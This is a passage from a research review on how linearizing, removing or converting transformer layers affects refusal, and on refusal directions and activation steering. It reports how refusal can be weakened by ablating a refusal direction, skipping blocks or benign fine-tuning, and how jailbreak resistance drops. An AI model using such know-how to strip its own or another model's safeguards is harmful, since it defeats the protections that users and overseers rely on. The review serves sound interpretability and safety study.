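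GPT-2 is an extreme case, because two directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping 95% of the variance is therefore a much weaker standard there than in a model whose variance is spread evenly. The test is also harsher than a linear swap, because it deletes information from the stream, whereas a surrogate distorts only the update and leaves the information already in the stream intact. Still, as in the earlier toy calculation, the information that matters for refusal could make up a very small share of the variance.

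*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) links approximation error to output more directly. Yoo splits each layer's effect into a tokenwise part, computed from the token's own vector, and a remainder. The tokenwise part is more flexible than a linear surrogate because Yoo fits a separate map to each neighborhood of similar vectors. Yoo then puts the tokenwise approximation into the running model and measures how much the predicted probabilities change.

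Larger errors generally changed the output more. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models, which have no attention, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that functionally significant computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because almost any error does more harm as it grows. A fair test would also disturb the tokenwise part by the same amount.

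The exception is more relevant to safety because it occurred where the linear maps fitted worst. In those cases, the correlation between the size of the error and its effect dropped to 0.06, so the size barely predicted the effect.

### Refusal after removing blocks

All of these experiments measured text prediction or general ability. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how replacing a block affects refusal. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues removed between two and seven blocks from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, and gave each model 100 unsafe and 100 harmless requests.

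The intact models refused 66 to 97% of the unsafe requests, and the cut models refused 29 to 51%. A combined safety score, which averages refusals of unsafe requests with answers to harmless ones, kept 75 to 85% of its value. This overstates how much safety behavior survived, because a model that never refuses anything still scores 50%. Mathematics and function calling (producing correctly formatted calls to software tools) declined more than refusal did, falling to at most 7% of their original scores in every model.

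For behavioral loss, this gives the intact model's refusal rate and a floor, though the floor comes from removing the blocks rather than mean-ablating them. It does not give the refusal rate with a surrogate. Dhoka and colleagues did try a linear patch, a map inserted in place of the removed blocks, and it restored some of the function calling. They report the patched model's average over six abilities but not its refusal rate. They have published item-by-item predictions for every run, so someone could probably calculate that rate without a new experiment.

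### Affine maps in place of attention

Attention layers are often easier to do without than whole blocks. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced attention layers in the 32-block Mistral-7B with affine maps and left the MLPs in place. They chose the layers whose outputs a linear map could best predict from their inputs. The intact model averaged 70.2 on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

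| Replaced or removed | Average with removal | Average with affine maps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 attention layers | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention layers | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 attention layers | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| 8 whole blocks | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| 12 whole blocks | 37.3 | 49.4 |

With eight attention layers replaced by affine maps, the model performs almost as well as the original, but it does nearly as well with eight layers removed. The result therefore mainly shows that those layers contribute little to performance on these benchmarks. The affine maps do clearly better than removal at 16 layers, but by then the model has lost much of its ability. MMLU accuracy drops from 62.3% with 12 layers replaced to 33.0% with 16. The removal method uses a different rule to choose which layers to drop, so the two columns don't compare exactly the same ones.

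These results don't show whether the dispensable layers are also dispensable for refusal. An affine map can't move information from the request to later token positions. If one of the replaced layers was copying evidence of a harmful request to the position where the reply begins, another layer would have to do it instead.

### Linear attention is not a linear surrogate

The "linear" in "linear attention" means that computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The output is not a linear function of the input, so linear attention is not a linear surrogate.

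In an attention layer, each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them linear functions of its vector. Ordinary attention compares the current query with every earlier key and averages the values, with weights proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the query. Each new token therefore needs access to all previous keys and values. As Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, explain, linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a chosen function. The layer can then keep a running sum of fixed size:

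Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜφ(qₜ).

Linear attention computes its output oₜ by multiplying queries, keys and values together. Even in the simplest case, where φ(x) = x, doubling every token's vector multiplies the output by eight, whereas a linear map would double it. Converting a model to linear attention therefore tests how much of the model's behavior survives when a different mechanism replaces the original attention, not whether a linear map can imitate attention.

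### What converted models keep

Conversion requires training, which commonly starts by matching each new layer's output to the old one's and then uses distillation, training the altered model to reproduce the original's predictions. Raje and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, replacing 27 of 36 attention layers, then added a stage in which the original model scores every token of text the converted model generates. The converted models kept 87 to 94% of the originals' performance on commonsense tests, 83 to 93% on mathematics and all of it on finding a fact in a long text.

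The extra stage addresses errors that build up along the text, much as errors in stacked surrogates build up through the layers. A wrong token changes the running sum, which affects every later prediction, and training on fixed text doesn't teach the model to recover. The best earlier conversion that Raje and colleagues tested kept only 68% of the original model's retrieval accuracy.

The nine ordinary attention layers left in place probably matter too. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) reports how models perform with only linear attention after light training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 73.0 for the original and 34.1 with no attention. Mistral-7B did better, averaging 50.8, compared with 68.3 for the original and 34.4 with no attention.

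An average can also hide a specific kind of damage. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After distillation, perplexity was only about 14% above the original model's, but accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 50.6% to 28.8%, close to guessing. To find out why, Bao gave the model 161 other questions four times each, rotating the order of the answers. It chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 questions it kept the same letter in all four rotations.

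A short round of training on multiple-choice and other question-and-answer tasks brought C-Eval accuracy back to 41.3%. The model had apparently kept much of the knowledge but lost the ability to connect it to an answer letter. Refusal could plausibly break in a similar way, with the model still recognizing harmful requests but no longer refusing them.

Bao also claims that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but the experiment did not test this, because the starting point was a base model with no persona or safety training to preserve. Bao trained the persona, a digital assistant called Qingyi, into the model after converting and repairing it, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. This shows that a converted model can learn a persona. Bao lists unstable refusal among the limitations but gives no counts.

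No published study appears to compare a model's refusal behavior before and after conversion. The new architecture need not prevent refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found related refusal directions in transformers and in models with little or no ordinary attention, but these models were trained separately, not converted from one another.

The retraining is a more obvious risk. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can make a safety-trained model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The repair training in Dhoka and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence. Their intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Repair with data that included safety examples largely restored these rates, while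 repair with data that lacked them left the model refusing 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Raje and colleagues trained on web text, code, mathematics, general instructions and retrieval problems, which probably included few examples of refusals.

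## Which layers produce refusal

No study has directly tested how linear surrogates affect refusal, so the nearest evidence comes from chat models that skip blocks to save computation. Shopkhoev and colleagues fit their linear map to a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but report only its benchmark scores and perplexity. Other experiments show which layers matter for refusal, but not whether refusal depends on those layers being nonlinear.

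### Skipping blocks in a chat model

FlexiDepth is a modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At each of the last 16 blocks, a small router sends each token through either the block or a small adapter network. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared FlexiDepth with the original model.

| Test | Original | FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT (plain requests) | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench (plain requests) | 3.8% | 12.0% |
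| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 70.4% | 65.7% |

The model kept most of its ability and still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Its refusals weakened mainly on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request with role play or some other framing. A safety test that used only plain requests would have missed most of this weakening.

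Li and Harris also built their own version, with adapters that more closely resemble surrogates. They first trained each adapter to reproduce the output of the block it replaces, then trained the adapters and router together on general instruction data. GSM8K accuracy was 67.8%, close to the original, but the model gave unsafe answers to 46.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. They then retrained only the router, using safety feedback, which lowered the unsafe answer rate to 30.2%.

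Removing the adapters from this final version gives a rough floor. GSM8K accuracy falls to 4.0% and unsafe answers rise to 39.2%. By the behavioral-loss formula, the version with adapters lost about 6% of the skipped blocks' contribution to mathematics and about 71% of their contribution to safety. The gap is large, although the safety figure is probably too high, because a model that can hardly do arithmetic may also write answers too garbled to be harmful.

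Unlike linear surrogates, these adapters contain a nonlinear function and a narrow middle layer that can't represent a full-rank matrix, so a linear map could do better or worse. The adapters receive only the current token's vector, as would a linear surrogate for a whole block.

Skipping blocks while the model read the prompt caused most of the unsafe answers. When Li and Harris ran all of FlexiDepth's blocks only during that phase, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%, though refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. Running all blocks only while the model wrote its answer reduced unsafe answers only to 36.4%.

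Restoring only block 18 or only block 20 while the model processed the prompt lowered the unsafe rate from 50.0% to 21.9%, but restoring only block 32 had no effect. All the rates are multiples of 1/32, so this test probably used very few prompts. Losing a single block rarely stops the model from refusing, even if losing several does. In another test, skipping one later block turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 refusals unchanged.

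*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. With fewer passes, Ouro-1.4B's GSM8K score fell from 78.3% to 70.0%, while its rate of helping with harmful requests tripled from 7.9% to 23.6%.

### Moving weights from a safe model to an unsafe one

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied weights from a safety-trained model into a model of the same shape without that training. They used one Qwen pair (RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and one Llama pair (saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B). They kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so before any copying the safety-trained model refuses all 30 and the other refuses none.

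| Refusals out of 30 | Qwen: MLPs moved | Qwen: attention moved | Llama: MLPs moved | Llama: attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

In a larger test on the Qwen pair, moving the MLPs gave 61 refusals out of 100, while moving the attention layers gave 8. The MLPs clearly had the larger effect, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, in these architectures, moving them transfers about four to seven times as many weights from the safe model. In the Llama pair, the safe model also had ordinary instruction training that the other model lacked, and the MLPs may carry some of that too.

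In the Qwen pair, moving the MLPs also transferred over-refusal. The model refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, and 33 of 100 in the larger test. The Llama model refused none, which Zong and colleagues take as a sign that its safety training transfers more selectively, but that result comes from only five harmless prompts. On SGXSTest, the same Llama model refused harmless and harmful requests at similar rates (3 of 18 and 4 of 30).

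To find which layers produce refusal, Zong and colleagues moved MLPs in groups of four layers, at each step adding the group that raised refusals most. They added layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the first choices were close or tied. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals out of 100, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. In the Llama pair, no group alone produced more than 2 out of 30, and on SGXSTest every group scored zero, so they used a tie-breaking rule to choose.

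In coarser transplants, which also moved attention weights, the half of the network that produced more refusals differed between the two pairs. For Qwen, transplanting the later half produced 44 refusals out of 100, and transplanting the first half produced 24. For Llama on TwinPrompt, the first half produced 18 out of 30 and the later half none.

Adding groups could also lower refusals. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one group to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Zong and colleagues conclude that groups interfere with one another, but a drop this small could be noise, because the models sampled their answers at random. For example, the Qwen model with all its MLPs moved appears three times in a test of 30 harmless requests, and it refused 3, 3 and 6 of them.

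### Recognizing harm and writing refusal

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that a transplant combines. It compares 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions.

Recognition was measured by training probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Probes on attention outputs had a higher average AUROC than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. Instruction tuning did not systematically improve these scores, so the base models already contained the information.

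To measure refusal, the study passed the residual stream at each depth through the model's final normalization and output matrix, then compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. A layer's contribution to refusal is how much more its output shifts this comparison toward refusal for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Instruction tuning increased the MLPs' contribution in all 18 model pairs. The median share of positive MLP contributions that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

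The refusal signal is also concentrated by position. In six models that reason before answering, MLPs added little to it during the reasoning and a great deal at the position just before the first word of the answer.

Weng and colleagues next tested whether the two steps are connected. They copied the outputs of several attention layers from a harmful request into the run for a matching harmless one. They then repeated this with a few later MLPs fixed at their original outputs for the harmless request. The table gives results with reasoning switched off. Its last column shows the share of the shift toward refusal words that fixing the MLPs removed.

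| Model | Refused of 100 harmless: original | Attention copied | Attention copied, MLPs held | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

In the first three models, much of the effect of attention on refusal passes through later MLPs. Holding attention layers at the same depths worked far less well. On separate prompts it removed at most 19% of the shift, and in two models it made the shift larger. Which later MLPs were held mattered less. Randomly chosen ones removed 30 to 84% of the shift, and in Gemma4-12B they did nearly as well as the selected ones.

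The pathway doesn't appear in every model or setting. Copying attention outputs did not increase refusals in Qwen3.5-9B, and with reasoning switched on it barely increased them in Qwen3-8B or Gemma4-12B.

Other evidence supports the distinction between recognition and refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harm probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned copies, 84 of which had become noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, every probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.9987, so an auditor who checked a modified model only there would find nothing wrong. At the last token before the answer, the same probes lost most of their separation between harmful and harmless requests in the copies with weakened refusal,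 and at their original threshold they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests.

### Why the depths differ

The transplant results most often place refusal in layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the network, while Weng and colleagues place it in the last quarter. The results differ partly because the evidence for layers 8 to 11 is weak, and probably also because the two methods can detect different things.

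Weng and colleagues' score detects refusal only once it appears as a preference for certain words. A middle layer that marks a request as "to be refused", in a form that later layers turn into words, would score close to zero. A transplant detects that layer's contribution if the receiving model's own later layers can use the mark. A transplant also changes the processing of every token, whereas Weng and colleagues measured one position at a time.

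Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found evidence for such a relay in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disrupting connections in the first half of the network turned a strong preference for refusal words into a strong preference against them. Restoring a single number per prompt token, the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15 of 28, reversed 94% of that shift. When they changed the same component in an intact model, 4% of the later connections were enough to carry 93% of the effect on refusals.

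This suggests that the two accounts describe different stages of one process, in which middle layers build a compact signal and later layers turn it into a refusal. This reading fits Cao and colleagues' finding that copies with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. It also fits the location of blocks 18 and 20 in FlexiDepth, just past the middle.

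### The wording of a refusal

Late layers may affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) identified about 50 MLP neurons in the last fifth of Qwen3-4B that control its standard refusal phrases. Disabling them changed the form of the reply for 80% of 520 harmful requests. Most often, the model replaced a formulaic refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Only three replies gave harmful help, all with disclaimers.

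In a smaller test in the same paper, 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance, a much worse result. The difference may come mainly from labeling, since the smaller test used short replies and had no separate category for warnings. Results also vary by model. Disabling 50 neurons weakened the preference for refusal words by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in one Gemma model.

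When layers are replaced with linear surrogates, the number of stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" could fall sharply even if the model gives barely any more harmful help. Measuring refusal therefore requires a judge that assesses the content of the model's responses.

A model may also have several routes to refusal. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, made four instruction-tuned models refuse more by silencing selected rows of their weight matrices. Two methods that selected mostly different rows both worked, while silencing random rows at the same depths did not. A surrogate that damages one route might therefore leave another intact.

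### Does refusal need the nonlinear part?

Even if MLPs produce refusal, the experiments don't show that a linear surrogate for an MLP would lose it. Moving an MLP's weights, freezing its output or disabling its neurons affects both the linear part Wx + b and the nonlinear residual ρ(x), whereas a linear surrogate removes only ρ(x).

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that just before the answer, an MLP writes an amount k of refusal if the request is harmful (h = 1) and none if it isn't (h = 0). The least-squares surrogate writes kĥ instead, where ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the MLP's input. On the calibration data, the average difference between what it writes for harmful and harmless requests is

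k × (mean of ĥ where h = 1 − mean of ĥ where h = 0) = k × R²ₕ,

where R²ₕ is the share of the variance in h that ĥ explains. The surrogate therefore keeps a fraction R²ₕ of the original difference.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high R²ₕ. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.9987, the lowest value Cao and colleagues found at the end of the request, and its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves of equal width. R²ₕ is then 0.82 if half the calibration examples are harmful requests, but 0.02 if one in a thousand is. In the second case, the surrogate loses 98% of the difference even though harm is almost perfectly readable from its input.

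This model may overstate how much refusal is lost in a swap, because it treats the MLP as switching refusal fully on or off. If the MLP instead wrote refusal in proportion to a linear harm score, replacing it with a linear surrogate would lose nothing. Nobody appears to have measured which description is more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that a linear map can produce refusal when its calibration data includes harmful requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a fitted linear map that shifts a model's activations toward refusal when the request is harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the share of jailbreaks refused from 48% to 92%. With a two-layer nonlinear network in place of the map, the model refused 93% but answered only 64% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 91% with the linear map. However, the map adds refusal to a model whose own MLPs still work, so these results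 don't show that a linear map could replace them.

A layer's overall R² would be a poor guide to how well its linear surrogate preserves refusal. High-variance outputs dominate R², and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the refusal decision occupies a low-variance channel. Low variance doesn't in itself make the fit worse in that channel, since ordinary least squares fits each output direction separately.

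The findings lead to different predictions for a swap:

| Evidence | Prediction for a linear swap |
|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues: MLPs carry most of the refusal that transfers | Replacing one MLP costs little refusal; replacing many could cost most of it, if their nonlinear part matters |
| Weng and colleagues: late MLPs write refusal just before the answer | Replacing late MLPs leaves harm readable but can weaken refusal |
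| Liu and colleagues: a few late neurons set the refusal template | In models like Qwen3-4B, replacing late MLPs changes the wording more than the rate of harmful help |
| Li and Harris: skipped blocks weaken resistance to jailbreaks | Replacing several blocks past the middle lets more jailbreaks through, while the model still refuses most plain requests |
| *AlphaSteer*: a linear map can add refusal | Surrogates keep more refusal if their calibration data includes harmful requests |

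One could test the main explanations by fitting two surrogates to the same late MLPs, one on ordinary text and the other on a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests. If refusal fell only with the first surrogate, the calibration data would explain the drop. If it fell with both, and by more than the balanced set's R²ₕ could explain, refusal would depend on something in the nonlinear residual beyond a simple harm switch.

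## Steering refusal with a vector

In a steering experiment, researchers add a refusal vector to the residual stream and observe how the later layers respond. This tests those layers without relying on the model to detect a harmful request first. If the layers respond almost linearly, linear surrogates for them should respond in much the same way.

### From two averages to one vector

The usual steering vector for refusal is the refusal direction, r: the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, here taken from the residual stream at one layer. Researchers add a multiple of it to the stream:

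h ← h + αr,

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model toward refusing and a negative α pushes it away.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in the model's activations controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Most later work on steering refusal builds on this result.

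Where researchers add a steering vector matters because later layers have to turn the added signal into words. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B on simple completions, such as the next item in a sequence of weekdays. Vectors worked when added near the end of the model but had no effect at the middle layer. Across 24 concepts in five models, steering worked best for concepts that could already be decoded from the model's activations using its own output matrix. But refusal vectors tend to work best near the middle of a model, so much of the conversion into words must happen in the layers that follow.

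### Where to measure refusal from

If r is the refusal direction, it seems natural to measure how much refusal an activation contains by how far it extends along r from zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is the wrong starting point, because typical activations lie far from it. They measure from the harmless average v₀ instead:

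a = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖².

On this scale, the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful request scores 1. The score is an affine function of the activation v, because v₀ contributes a constant.

Suppose harmless activations average 6 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 10. An intervention that moves an activation to zero overshoots the harmless average by 6, which is 1.5 times the gap between the groups, and may put the activation outside the model's normal range. Marshall and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a recurrent model from the RWKV family, which produced strings of numbers and word fragments. The model wrote normal sentences when they used the harmless average as the reference point instead of zero.

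The reference point also makes steering more predictable. Adding r moves every activation by the same amount, so the result still depends on how much refusal signal the prompt produced. Marshall and colleagues instead set a to a chosen value, whatever it was before. In tests on ten models, this controlled refusal more consistently than adding r. The control was still imperfect, since Llama 3 8B Instruct responded almost identically to harmful and harmless requests only when a was somewhat below 0 or above 1.

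Replacing a layer with a linear surrogate can move the reference point v₀. A least-squares surrogate with a constant term exactly reproduces the layer's average output on the calibration data, but not necessarily its average on harmless requests. Anyone steering a model with surrogates should therefore measure v₀ again after replacing the layer.

### What a fully linear response would look like

Suppose affine surrogates replace every block after the steering layer. A chain of affine maps is itself affine, so the final residual stream is Mh + c, with the same matrix M and vector c for every prompt. Steering changes it to

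M(h + αr) + c = (Mh + c) + αMr.

The change, αMr, is proportional to α and the same for every prompt. Before the model scores the possible next tokens, only the final normalization step can break this proportionality or make the change depend on the prompt.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar approximation for a real model under weak steering. The scores change by roughly αJ(x)r, where J(x) is a matrix of slopes that depends on the prompt x. The change can therefore be proportional to the steering strength α on each prompt and still differ between prompts. A fixed surrogate would not reproduce those differences.

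The same change in scores can still have different effects on behavior, because a model that is already close to refusing needs only a small change to refuse. S-shaped curves in behavior, like the one for short and long time horizons mentioned earlier, are also compatible with linear layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified model whose scores are an exactly linear function of its internal vector. As steering strength rises, the probability of the target concept still follows an S-shaped curve, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

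### Steering with fixed attention patterns

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made part of the later network linear while steering refusal. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Steering toward refusal made the models refuse nearly all the harmless requests, and steering away from it made them answer about 83% of the harmful ones.

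An attention layer averages the tokens' values using a set of weights called an attention pattern. The pattern is a nonlinear function of the residual stream, but once it is fixed, the layer's output is linear in its normalized input. At every step as the model generated a reply, Cheng and colleagues ran it without steering, saved all its attention patterns, and imposed them on a steered run over the same text.

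They also tried three other interventions. One fixed the attention values at their unsteered levels. The other two removed the steering vector's direct effect on either the attention values or the MLPs by subtracting the vector from their input. The table gives the average effect of ordinary steering and how much of it each intervention removed, in percentage points.

| | Steering toward refusal | Steering away from refusal |
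|---|---|---|
| Effect of ordinary steering | 98 | 81 |
| Lost with attention patterns fixed | 6 | 11 |
| Lost with attention values fixed | 67 | 61 |
| Lost without the direct effect on attention values | 46 | 48 |
| Lost without the direct effect on MLPs | 46 | 44 |

Fixing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83 points on average, or about a tenth. The largest reduction was 15 points, in Llama when steering away from refusal. Steering refusal therefore depends very little on changes in the attention patterns.

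The vector's main route through attention is close to linear. Each attention head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and normalization rescales the result. The tokens a head attends to hardly matter, because its attention weights add up to one and the vector is the same at every token. In Gemma, one head turned the vector into a signal for words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition".

This is only a partial linearization, however. The MLPs and normalization steps stayed nonlinear, and the MLPs matter, since removing the vector's direct effect on them caused a drop of about 45 points. As in the earlier MLP experiments, that figure includes the linear part of their response, which a surrogate would keep. The attention patterns also came from a new unsteered run for every prompt and every new token, whereas a surrogate uses one map throughout. Steering could still affect these patterns,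 because that run's input included the text the steered model had already generated.

Cheng and colleagues also found that about a tenth of the connections between later components recovered 85% of steering's effect on the model's preferred next words. Vectors built in three ways relied on largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Whether a surrogate preserves steering therefore depends on how well it copies these connections, which its overall R² may not show.

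### Predicting the effect of small pushes

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* contains the closest test of a fully linear surrogate for the steering response. It covers three sizes of GPT-2 and ten classification tasks, including sentiment, irony and toxicity, none of which involves refusal.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the vectors of all the earlier tokens fixed and estimated how a small change to the last token's vector passes through each block. They then compressed these estimates into a linear model with 32 dimensions, compared with 1,280 in GPT-2 Large. The surrogate predicted how strongly a push at each layer would affect the final activation's score for a concept. To measure the actual effect at layer k, they added and subtracted a small multiple ε of the concept direction and computed

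gain = (score after adding − score after subtracting) / 2ε.

Each concept direction had length 1, and ε was 0.1 in the main tests. The table shows how well the predicted and measured gains agreed across layers, averaged over the ten tasks.

| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Prediction was much worse in the two smaller models. It also got worse when the surrogate had too few dimensions, or when the researchers chose those dimensions at random instead of by following how a push spreads through the network. In GPT-2 Large, the surrogate also helped plan how to divide a push across layers. Pushing each layer in proportion to its predicted gain usually took between a fifth and a half of the energy (the sum of the squared strengths) needed when pushing equally at every layer.

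These results are less informative about steering at full strength than the correlations suggest. Correlation compares only the shape of two curves, so a surrogate that predicted half the true effect at every layer would still have a correlation of 1. The gain formula also removes some of the curvature. If the score changes by gε + qε² when ε is added, it changes by −gε + qε² when ε is subtracted, and the q terms cancel when one change is subtracted from the other. In the planning test, the researchers found the necessary strength by trying different values in the full model, so the test did not measure whether the surrogate could predict it.

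Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply a similar idea to behaviors that include refusal. They approximate each block by its slopes around an average activation and report that these slopes are similar for different activations at the same layer, as a fixed surrogate requires. Their method outperformed other ways of steering. But it measures the actual activation at every layer and adjusts the steering in response, so it can succeed even when the linear prediction is somewhat wrong.

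### Large pushes

Linear predictions should become less reliable as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a transformer, a large enough αr outweighs everything else in the stream, including the prompt, because normalization limits how much the later blocks can add. The output then depends only on the steering vector r. In a model with affine surrogates, the later blocks' contributions would keep growing with α, and the output would depend on Mr instead of r. Both models would ignore the prompt but could produce different words.

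The same paper tested eleven models and twelve concepts, among them "evil", "lying" and "sycophancy". As steering strength increased, the share of replies showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. At low strengths, damage to ordinary text prediction grew with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter. The damage leveled off at high strengths.

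Some steering vectors work only at strengths far beyond the model's normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the natural difference between the model's activations on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and on prompts that did not. In the two cases they tested, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference, and vectors of natural length did little. A surrogate fitted on ordinary activations would have to extrapolate a long way to predict the effect of such long vectors.

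Refusal vectors don't have to be so extreme. At a strength of 1, the vector is exactly as long as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and Cheng and colleagues selected their average-based vectors at strengths of 1 and −1. The intervention is still somewhat unnatural, because they measured the difference at one token position and added it at all of them.

### More than one kind of refusal

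Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They distinguished between refusals that come from safety training and refusals of harmless requests when the model is told to refuse everything. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one, two, three or five directions, and counted steering as successful only if the reply was also coherent.

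Removing one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals, and removing more barely helped. This agrees with the 2024 result, although several different directions worked about equally well. For refusal in general, removing even five directions was not enough: Llama still refused, while Qwen refused less but produced incoherent text. The safety-refusal directions had little effect on instructed refusals.

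The comparison is imperfect because the directions for safety refusals came from activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, while those for general refusal came from activations at the end of complete replies that either refused or complied. The general-refusal directions may therefore partly describe what a finished refusal looks like rather than what makes the model refuse. Work published in May 2026 examines nonlinear refusal features, which no fixed set of directions would fully capture.

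An affine map can carry five directions as easily as one, so the number of directions doesn't determine whether a surrogate can preserve the steering response. The difference between the two kinds of refusal matters more for choosing prompts. A surrogate could preserve the response to the safety direction but lose the model's ability to follow an instruction to refuse, and a test on harmful requests alone would not detect this loss.

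### When steering goes the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how consistently steering vectors work across prompts. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior, such as whether it would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. None of the sets tested refusal of harmful requests. On about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

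Vectors worked better when the individual differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. Changing the format of the training prompts made little difference to average performance, even though the resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The evidence is correlational, and Braun did not test whether a nonlinear method would work better on the difficult sets.

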